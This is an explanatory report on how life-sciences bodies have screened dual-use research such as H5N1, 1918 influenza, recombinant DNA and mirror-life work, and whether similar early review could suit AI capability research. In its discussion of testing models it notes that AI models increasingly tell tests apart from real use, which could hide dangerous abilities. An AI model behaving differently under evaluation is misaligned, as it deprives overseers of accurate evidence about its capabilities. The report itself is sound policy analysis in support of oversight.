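# Screening AI Research for Dangerous Capability Before It Appears: What the Life-Sciences Record Shows

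## What is early review of research, and why consider it for AI?

Early review means examining research for possible serious harm before the harmful result exists. Reviewers may look at a proposal, ongoing laboratory work, or a manuscript before publication. Biologists have practiced it in some form since the mid-1970s, when a meeting at Asilomar in California set terms for experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Much of the debate since then has been about pathogen research, particularly whether to fund experiments that might make a virus more dangerous, how to run them, and how much of them to publish. AI developers and governments now face a similar question. Much AI research makes models more capable in general, and some of the resulting capabilities are dangerous, but often nobody can identify the danger while the research is under way.

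### The terms

The phrase "dual use" comes from military policy. It first meant research with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the classic case, according to the National Academies' 2017 committee report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*. In biology it has come to mean legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm. One much-discussed example is a 2001 Australian study that produced a strain of mousepox lethal even to vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a disease of mice, but people worried that someone might try something similar with smallpox.

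Almost all life-sciences research could count as "dual use" if the term is taken literally. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen knife, which is both a household necessity and a common weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the U.S. government set up in 2005 to advise it on risky research, therefore defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern, or DURC. This is research that one can reasonably anticipate will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, mentions work that makes a pathogen such as Ebola virus more harmful as a candidate. Because the definition depends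 on what a competent person could anticipate, reviewers can apply it before anyone has obtained the result.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it threatens nobody, such as altering a bacterium to make human insulin. The phrase entered public debate in 2011 because of two projects in which researchers made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), U.S. policies since then have used the term narrowly, for studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The report also warns that an experiment can unintentionally make a pathogen more virulent or more transmissible, which matters to anyone who reviews research in advance.

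*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas older software did one job. For example, the same language model can summarize a contract and then write computer code. Capability research aims to make such models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. One recent line of this research lets a model use extra computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, which brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

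A latent capability is a dangerous ability that a line of research makes possible or likely but that no system yet shows. The clearest examples are visible only in hindsight. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had almost never managed to build such attacks on its own. The ability was latent at that point because ordinary research on better coding and reasoning was about to produce it, but no existing Anthropic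 model had it.

### Where review can happen

Several people can refuse a biologist's proposed experiment or ask for changes, and the funder is usually the first. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much U.S. biomedical research, the experts who score a proposal for scientific merit also look for hazards. Staff then complete a safety checklist for the proposals those experts recommend, according to GAO. Since 2017, the health department has had its own further review for proposals that involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

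The American rules are changing. On July 20, 2026, the White House replaced its policies on dual-use research of concern with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Before applying for federal money, researchers must now attest in writing whether their work falls into a class that the government will not fund or a second class that it might. A single independent body reviews proposals in the second class. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

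Once the work starts, most of the responsibility moves to the university or laboratory. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic-engineering work must have an institutional biosafety committee, which checks containment, procedures and training to prevent accidents. A second panel, called an institutional review entity, handles biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse, though some institutions use the same people for both. Experiments can also produce unexpected results at this stage. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher whose experiment may have entered the prohibited class must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

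At the publication stage, a journal editor makes the decision. In 2003, editors of major life-sciences journals jointly said they might ask for changes to a paper, or decline to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. Federal agencies can ask the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for an opinion, but the board has no legal power to block publication. In 2005, it reviewed a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and favored publication with some added text, but *Science* published the paper without the additions.

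Release, the last point, means handing over a sample of the organism or the AI model itself, rather than a description of it. In biology, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous organisms. In AI, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. But Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, nobody can recall them.

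The committee behind the 2017 National Academies report concluded that intervening early is more appropriate than intervening at publication, and likely to be more effective. A 2004 study under the geneticist Gerald Fink had already given the main reason, which is that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers may have shared the results at meetings and with colleagues. Fink's committee still wanted a check at publication, because nothing else spreads a result so widely. The preference for early review seems right, but it rests on the judgment of experienced people. Nobody had measured the stages against each other, and the 2017 committee noted that few cases had ever received detailed review. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes as a model, divides responsibility among scientists, institutions, funders,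 publishers and governments rather than relying on any one stage.

### Reviewing a line of research and testing a finished model

In the familiar AI safety check, evaluators give an existing model hazardous tasks and record how far it gets. Reviewers of a line of research instead start with a plan and some earlier results, and try to work out what would become possible if the plan succeeded.

Where a test is possible, it is better evidence than a forecast because it rests on something observed. But Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. Even a perfect test would not reveal a latent capability, because the model being tested does not have it. A flawless evaluation of Opus 4.6, for example,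 would have correctly found almost no ability to build attacks unaided, but that finding would have been little use for predicting what the next model could do.

No biosafety committee would approve a plan to build a more transmissible virus and only then find out whether it was dangerous, because building it is itself hazardous. AI developers have more leeway because they can train a model, test it and then limit who gets it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which went at first only to selected industry partners and open-source developers. But a late test cannot undo the research. By then the developer has spent the money, its staff know how to repeat the work, and if the method was published along the way, its competitors do too. Early review is worth considering for AI mainly because all this happens before there is a model to test.

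### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting in the interval means acting with little knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a sentence that Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes. By the time the need is apparent, he continued, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the need cannot be foreseen because young technologies are still in flux. Their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them at scale and arrange social and economic life around them. By then, many people have reasons to keep things as they are.

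Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI policy, the "evidence dilemma". Models gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work.

Collingridge's dilemma does not rule out early review, although a strict reading would imply that reviewers can never know enough while they can still change something. Collingridge was writing about the social consequences of technologies, which depend on what very large numbers of people do with them. A panel reviewing one proposal has a narrower question to answer. Virologists can say something in advance about whether a planned change might help a flu virus spread between mammals, and the National Academies committee held that reviewers can, in principle, identify DURC before the work begins or when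 an unusual finding appears. It is much less clear whether reviewers could make similar forecasts about AI capability research. Early review has a chance if forecasting what a new training method will lead to is like forecasting the result of a flu experiment, but probably not if it is like predicting in 1980 what personal computers would do to society.

### False alarms and misses

Any system of review needs a trigger, which is the rule for deciding which research must go to reviewers. A trigger can lead to a false alarm, when review flags, delays or stops harmless research, or a miss, when review fails to flag research of real concern in time.

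A hypothetical example shows how false alarms and missed dangers are linked. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would lead to something dangerous. A loose trigger for review catches 9 of the 10 but also flags one in ten of the harmless proposals, which makes 99 false alarms. Only one in twelve of the 108 flagged proposals is dangerous. After complaints, the funder tightens the rule until it flags only one harmless proposal in a hundred. False alarms fall to about 10, but the stricter rule might catch only 5 of the dangerous proposals, and the other 5 would go ahead without review. Because dangerous research is rare, even a fairly accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms, so the funder is under constant pressure to tighten it.

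The drafters of every trigger therefore choose which error to tolerate, whether or not they say so. The U.S. government's 2026 policy sets its threshold at outcomes that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. To catch risky work that was missed, the new review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not in a risky class. Nine days after the policy appeared, the American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the policy's definitions are so broad that shutting down the research they cover would hamper the country's response to infectious disease.

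The trade-off holds only while the reviewers' knowledge stays the same. Better information or better reviewers can reduce both errors at once, and a trigger aimed at the wrong thing can increase both. The National Academies committee thought the DURC rules of 2017 had this fault because they did not capture concerns in newer fields such as genome editing and computational modeling, and may have constrained work on certain listed pathogens more than security required.

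It is hard to count afterwards how often reviewers stopped harmless research or let dangerous research through. A stopped project produces no results that could show it was harmless, and people may not notice that a dangerous one was approved unless someone misuses it. Any judgment of how well early review has worked in biology has to take these gaps into account.

### The question for AI

In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed extending the DURC framework to AI. They saw nothing in the definition that confines it to biology, and they rewrote NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment for large language models. For instance, enhancing the harmful consequences of a pathogen became using models for persuasive disinformation or stronger cyberattacks. Such entries give a reviewer little help in telling AI projects apart, because they describe what people might do with a model, whereas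 NSABB's describe what an experiment would do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would place all powerful generative AI research under DURC, and a trigger that covers that whole field cannot help reviewers choose which projects to examine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* instead proposes aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions.

Existing policy focuses more on biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for assessing biology research that uses AI, both before it begins and throughout its life. The U.S. government does not prohibit purely computational work under its 2026 policy unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, though it plans an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. The policy does not cover research that makes general-purpose models better at coding or reasoning, which is the kind of research that led to Mythos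 Preview.

Whether AI research should have its own early review depends on two questions. The first is whether the biological record shows that reviewers can identify dangerous work in advance without raising more false alarms than a research field can tolerate. The second is whether any success they have had would carry over to AI, or depended on features of pathogens that have no counterpart in AI research.

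## How have life-sciences bodies decided which research to flag?

The United States first flagged research by the laboratory technique it used. In June 1976, a year after the Asilomar meeting, NIH issued guidelines for any research it funded that joined DNA from different organisms. Funded researchers had to follow the guidelines only if they used this technique, whatever they hoped to learn.

The NIH guidelines sorted experiments by how much containment they needed. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, roughly an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility built for the purpose. A separate scale set how much researchers had to weaken the host bacterium so that it would die if it escaped. The required levels depended largely on the source of the DNA. Scientists thought primate DNA was more likely than DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates to carry viruses that could infect people,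 so it required stricter containment. NIH also banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

A researcher could work out nearly all of this from the plan of the experiment, and two people reading the same plan would usually reach the same level. NIH has since relaxed and rewritten the guidelines many times, but they still apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they don't cover a laboratory that grows an unmodified dangerous pathogen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. According to the comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft, the policy would cover toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease if the work carries a known or potential risk to human health. Comments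 closed on October 19, 2026.

### From accidents to misuse

The 1976 guidelines aimed to prevent accidents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, policymakers worried more about people who might misuse published science. In 2004 Gerald Fink's committee proposed that reviewers look for seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals, make a pathogen more virulent, make it more transmissible, change the range of hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee named no organisms. It wanted existing biosafety committees to do the first review, so people used to thinking about spills and infections would also have to think about adversaries.

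In 2007, NSABB proposed a framework that turned this idea into a two-part test. Reviewers would use seven similar categories of experiment to find candidates, then apply the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to decide which ones mattered. The definition covers only what one can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding", so a researcher is not at fault for failing to foresee something nobody knew. The misuse must also be direct, which excludes a finding that would need years of further work before it could hurt anyone. The researcher in charge of the project would make the first decision. The framework was only advice, and no federal policy put it into practice until 2012.

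### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, issued in March 2012, told federal agencies to look for DURC in the work they funded or conducted. It also added a list. A project came up for review only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to produce, aim at or be reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects:

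- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent from the list

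If a project met both criteria, the agency decided whether it also met the definition of DURC. The government had narrowed NSABB's wording to require a "significant" threat with "broad" potential consequences. Reviewers could look up the answer to the question about the agent, but they had to forecast the answers to the other two.

A project found to be DURC could still go ahead. The agency worked out a plan with the researcher or institution to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment's design, adding security or agreeing on how to publish the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for redactions, classify the work or end its funding. Agencies had to read progress reports as well as proposals, because an experiment may produce something nobody planned.

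A companion policy of September 2014 gave universities and other research institutions the same task. Before finalizing it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public whether its scope was right. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) includes 18 comments on widening the scope, of which 11 favored the proposed scope or a narrower one and 7 favored a wider one. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that had one of the seven effects, which is close to what the government did twelve years later. OSTP kept the list because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. It also left officially recognized weakened strains of the 15 agents out of the policy.

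### Pandemic pathogens

The 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens defined them by their properties rather than by a list of organisms. A pathogen counted if it was likely to be highly virulent and to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and if its transmissibility or virulence resulted from enhancement. Unmodified viruses from nature did not count, and the framework made exceptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development. When NIH considered funding a project that it could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it was supposed to refer the proposal to a panel at the health department. The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred, and it asked, among other things, whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

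*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 succeeded the DURC policies. It kept their three-part structure but listed nine effects and many more agents. The agents included every organism and toxin regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program, every human pathogen in NIH's highest risk group, and most of those in the group below, with exceptions such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. If a new or hybrid agent had not yet been classified, the institution had to determine which of the four biosafety levels the work required. Agents requiring level 3 or 4 were in scope, so the policy could cover new agents without officials having to amend the list.

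Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework. It covered work reasonably anticipated to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The resulting pathogen needed only to be likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, whereas the 2017 framework had required high virulence. The starting pathogen did not need any pandemic potential of its own. The institution and the funding agency reviewed Category 1 projects, while Category 2 projects also went to the agency's parent department if it had one.

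Agencies had a year to prepare for this policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. Two days later, NIH used its *Implementation Update* to rescind its notice putting the 2024 policy into effect and to stop accepting applications for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research.

### The 2026 policy

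The replacement policy of July 20, 2026 describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It drops the list of 15 agents and applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause disease in a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage natural resources. The seven outcomes it covers are nearly the same as the seven effects listed in 2012, with a few changes that widen them. The item on immunity no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the item on extinct agents now covers all of them. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

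These outcomes alone would cover a great deal of ordinary biology. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test treatments, which changes the range of hosts it infects. A further test, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", is meant to exclude such work. The U.S. government defines these consequences as substantially negative effects on at least one critical area or system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. The harm can also be an "information hazard", meaning that what people learn from the research may be dangerous even if no organism leaves the laboratory.

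Research that passes both tests is either prohibited or subject to review, depending on how likely the outcome is. The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which seeks one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. An agency may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" result in one of the outcomes, after an independent body has checked that it does not meet the definition of the prohibited kind.

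The policy sets the lower limit for review at "a non-trivial likelihood", its definition of "has the potential". The wording comes almost unchanged from the 2024 policy, where it defined "reasonably anticipated". The policy has no matching definition of "substantial risk". If experts put the chance of a worrying outcome at one in a thousand, the project would probably need no special review. At one in twenty it might count as potential research, and at one in two it would presumably be prohibited. These figures are only illustrative because the policy gives none, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about a project at one in five. If the researcher is deliberately trying to produce the outcome, the work is prohibited whatever the odds.

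The new definition matters more than the old one did. A project that met the definition in the 2012 policy usually needed a plan to reduce its risk, while one that meets the 2026 definition cannot receive federal money. A footnote says that the benefit of research toward medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm, but it does not explain how this could make a project that meets the definition eligible for funding.

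The policy's section on international research does use lists. The government will not fund life-sciences research in countries of concern, or research outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern, whatever the experiment. Officials must publish a list of these entities and review it at least once a year.

### How a proposal moves through the 2026 policy

Before a virologist at an American university applies for federal money to study how a bird-flu virus might adapt to mammals, she must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it may, she and her university's institutional review entity must complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes in. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The university also attests that it has evaluated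 the proposal, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate.

The funding agency checks the researcher's answer for every life-sciences proposal it is considering, and is supposed to catch projects that she or the university missed. If it wants to fund her proposal, she and the review entity write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to show how she will change the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place. Better locks or stricter training would not be enough if the experiment still had a substantial risk of producing one of the seven outcomes.

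The file then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in virology-related fields and people from law enforcement, national security and ethics. Intelligence agencies will be able to contribute information. Although the panel is called independent, federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for work that is critical to national security or to the response to a declared emergency. The funding agency makes the final decision. If the project goes ahead, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following her plan.

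If the virologist instead attests that her work is in neither class, and the university and agency agree, the panel does not review the proposal. She must still evaluate her work continually once it is funded, and halt it if it begins to look like potential dangerous gain-of-function research. OSTP and the White House budget office may audit the agencies' attestation records, and OSTP may review a subset of studies to see whether agencies apply the policy consistently. The panel may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Even if it audits the full 25%, chosen at random, a false attestation has a 75% chance of not being audited by the panel that year.

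The penalties may do more to keep people careful. A researcher who deliberately makes a false attestation can lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The same can happen if she fails to recognize and report prohibited research that nobody anticipated. Her violation may also count as the university's. Funding agreements will describe compliance as "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses. These penalties give a researcher good reason to report a borderline project, but also a reason to choose a different one, and the policy has no way of recording that choice.

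### Which deadlines have agencies met?

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the independent panel. Funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions, and officials had the same deadline to publish the list of entities of concern. Departments have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to adapt the policy to their own missions, and institutions have until then to set up their review entities and training.

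As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that the panel, the guidance or the list exists. Agencies may still have met the October and November deadlines without press coverage, and the January deadline has not arrived.

Delays in setting up a review process prolong the pause on projects that have already been flagged. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, NIH said the suspension under the 2025 executive order would end only when both the guidance and the review mechanism were in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. Many of them had probably been waiting for more than a year without the review that was supposed to follow, since NIH told researchers to identify such work in the summer of 2025.

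### Purely computational work

US rules have never required dual use research of concern (DURC) review for work done entirely on a computer. In 2013, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked whether to include such work. Two commenters supported including it and two others wanted more guidance if it was included, but the 2014 policy covered only research that directly involved one of the listed agents. The 2024 policy addressed computational work through voluntary guidance.

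The 2026 policy covers the subject in more detail but reaches much the same result. It exempts even the use of computational models to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules on dangerous gain-of-function research apply once someone proposes to create or modify an actual agent based on that design. OSTP is to convene an interagency group on AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project.

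This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent laboratory accidents, but it is harder to reconcile with the government's concern about misuse. The policy includes information hazards among the harms to avoid, yet it largely exempts a kind of research that produces only information. One defense is that untested designs are often wrong, so a proposal to build one is a natural point for a check. But that check covers only people who seek federal money to build the design or who work at an institution that receives federal money.

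### Dutch export licenses

The Netherlands has applied a trade rule to research. European Union law requires a license to send listed dual-use goods and technology outside the Union, and the list includes certain pathogens and information about them. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two H5N1 ferret projects, that he needed a license to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the license.

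The law exempts "basic scientific research" and information that is already public. Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, argued in court that his paper qualified. A district court disagreed in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the main question open. Unlike the American rules, this one has the force of law and applies regardless of who paid for the research. It is weak as early review because it applies when information leaves the country, after the experiment is over.

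### Lists and judged consequences

The table compares the rules. The Fink and NSABB entries were proposals, so their columns show what each body recommended.

| Trigger | What reviewers examine | Who decides | Stage | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Use of recombinant DNA, then its source and the containment needed | Researcher, institution's committee and NIH | Before the experiment | Work with unmodified pathogens; research without NIH support |
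| Fink report, 2004 | Seven kinds of experiment | Institutional biosafety committee first | Before the experiment, with a later check at publication | Experiments of other kinds |
| NSABB framework, 2007 | Seven categories, then the DURC definition | Researcher first, then institution | Throughout the research | Research whose misuse would be indirect or unforeseeable |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 agents, seven effects, then the DURC definition | Funding agency; institution as well from 2015 | Proposal and progress reports | Other agents; institutions without federal life-sciences money |
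| Pandemic pathogen framework, 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Funding agency refers; health department panel reviews | Before funding | Surveillance, vaccine development, privately funded work |
| Two-category policy, 2024 | Category 1: longer list and nine effects. Category 2: enhanced pandemic potential | Institution and agency; department for Category 2 | Proposal and throughout | Most privately funded work; computational work |
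| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Seven outcomes and their societal consequences | Researcher, institution and agency; independent panel advises | Proposal and throughout | Most privately funded work; most computational work |
| Dutch export licensing, 2012 | Listed pathogens and related technology | Export authorities | Before information leaves the European Union | Basic research; public information |

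The American rules after 1976 mostly apply to researchers through their funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) points out that federal research policies generally do not cover privately funded work, and that the only overarching law with enforceable penalties is the one behind the Select Agent Program. The 2026 policy narrows this gap slightly. A university that takes federal life-sciences money must now look for risky projects funded by other sponsors and report them every year. A company with no federal money has no such duty, though the government plans to explore rules for private research.

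The main argument for a list is that people can apply it consistently. Biologists can tell whether a project uses Ebola virus without forecasting its results, and most can see at once that they have nothing to declare. But a list covers only the dangers that officials had in mind when they wrote it. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents, so the 2012 policy would not have required review of a repeat of the Australian experiment that did much to start the debate. The 2026 test could cover such a repeat, but only if somebody foresaw the result.

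A test based on consequences can cover dangerous research on any organism, but it requires every applicant to predict the consequences of their work. It is unclear how heavy that burden is. One institution told OSTP in 2013 that it already reviewed all its recombinant DNA research and all its work at biosafety level 3 for dual-use concerns, and that a wider federal scope would add no burden. This is only one institution's account, and the review it described did not carry the threat of a funding ban.

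Category 1 of the 2024 policy combined a list with a biosafety-level test, which looks like the better design. Most researchers could quickly see from the list that they were outside the rule, while the test covered dangerous organisms that the list's drafters had not thought of. The combination would still have missed mousepox, and the government abandoned it before anyone could learn how well it worked.

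## When did review find a hazard before anyone was harmed?

In four well-known cases, someone raised a concern before any known harm. Scientists with no formal duty to review research noticed the hazards of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and mirror life in the 2020s while the dangerous work was still only planned. The other two cases, both involving influenza viruses, went to NSABB, the government's advisory board, after the experiments were finished and the papers written.

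### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment to a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who was teaching the course, telephoned Berg to object. If the bacteria escaped, they could settle in someone's gut with the virus's DNA inside them, and nobody knew whether that might cause cancer. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

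By June 1973 the worry had spread beyond one laboratory. At a research conference in New Hampshire that month, Herbert Boyer described a method, developed with Stanley Cohen, that would let many groups join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee's members admitted that they were judging potential risk with very little experimental data. Their request had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere observed it.

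When about 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975, most of the scientists wanted to resume their research. Since nobody had measured the hazard, they ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to a level of containment. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, pressed for host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The meeting ended the general pause but kept a few experiments off limits, and NIH took most of the ideas for its 1976 guidelines from it. The organizers left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

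It helped that the field was small and that the people asking for restraint would lose time by it themselves. The hazard was also easy to describe from the plan alone. Anyone who knew what SV40 did could see why putting its DNA in a gut bacterium might be dangerous, though nobody knew how likely the harm was.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. In 1997 Jeffery Taubenberger's group at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology began publishing fragments of the virus's genes, recovered from preserved tissue. By 2005 the group had published five of the genome's eight segments, and a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used the full sequence to rebuild the live virus and study why it was so deadly.

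CDC knew about the project throughout, and its own committees had approved the containment. NSABB heard of it only in late September 2005, when Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, asked for an opinion days before *Science* was due to publish. The board had held its first meeting that summer. Its members discussed the paper by telephone and voted unanimously for publication, judging that the benefits for vaccines and treatments outweighed the risk of misuse. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, said he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government classified the paper.

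By then a refusal would have achieved little, because the virus already existed and *Nature* was about to print the last three gene segments. The government took a more useful step in October 2005 by adding the reconstructed virus to the list of organisms that laboratories need federal permission to hold.

### The H5N1 studies

NIH paid for both of the projects that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It flagged neither as dual-use research of concern. A reviewer could easily have foreseen the hazard, since the researchers were trying to find out whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, and NSABB had named transmissibility as a warning sign in 2007. But no federal policy yet required anyone to look for such hazards.

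The alarm began in the second half of 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta and the two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the papers were so controversial because a few changes to the virus had been enough, and people with only basic training might be able to use the information. Both were founding members of NSABB, and they suspect that the board did not know what a troubling paper would look like until it saw these two.

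In November 2011 NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. Amy Patterson, then NIH's associate director for science policy, called this an unprecedented recommendation for an unprecedented scenario. Patterson (2012) set out the considerations on each side in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Withholding the details would keep them from terrorists but might slow preparations for an outbreak. Full publication would let other scientists check the findings and let health officials watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, but it would also make misuse easier. Some critics thought this debate came too late and nobody should have done the experiments.

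On January 20, 2012, leading H5N1 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time for an international discussion, and some feared heavy-handed regulation. The signatories didn't end the pause until January 2013, and US-funded laboratories still had to wait for new federal funding rules after that.

NSABB changed its advice in March 2012. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that February, experts had concluded that it would be better to delay the full papers than to publish redacted versions sooner. Both teams then revised their manuscripts, and Fouchier's team clarified that the ferret-adapted virus was not highly lethal when it spread through the air. The board met again in late March to consider the revised papers, unpublished data on human infections and a classified security briefing.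 It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but not as the manuscript was then written. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

The board reversed its position partly because of new evidence and partly because redaction had turned out to be impractical. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the U.S. government treats the results of fundamental research as either open or classified, and Imperiale and Casadevall point out that classification made no sense for work already done in open laboratories. No system existed for giving the details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did, which is hard to judge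 from outside.

The most lasting effect was on later proposals. The first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), which covered highly pathogenic bird flu, came out on March 29, 2012, the day before the board announced its new advice. From then on, someone had to review a project like Fouchier's before NIH funded it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life mostly uses only one form, making proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

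In 1992, scientists writing in *Science* warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). In 2019 the U.S. National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. The Chinese and European governments also supported related work. The American DURC rules did not cover the 2019 grant because mirror cells were not on their list of agents.

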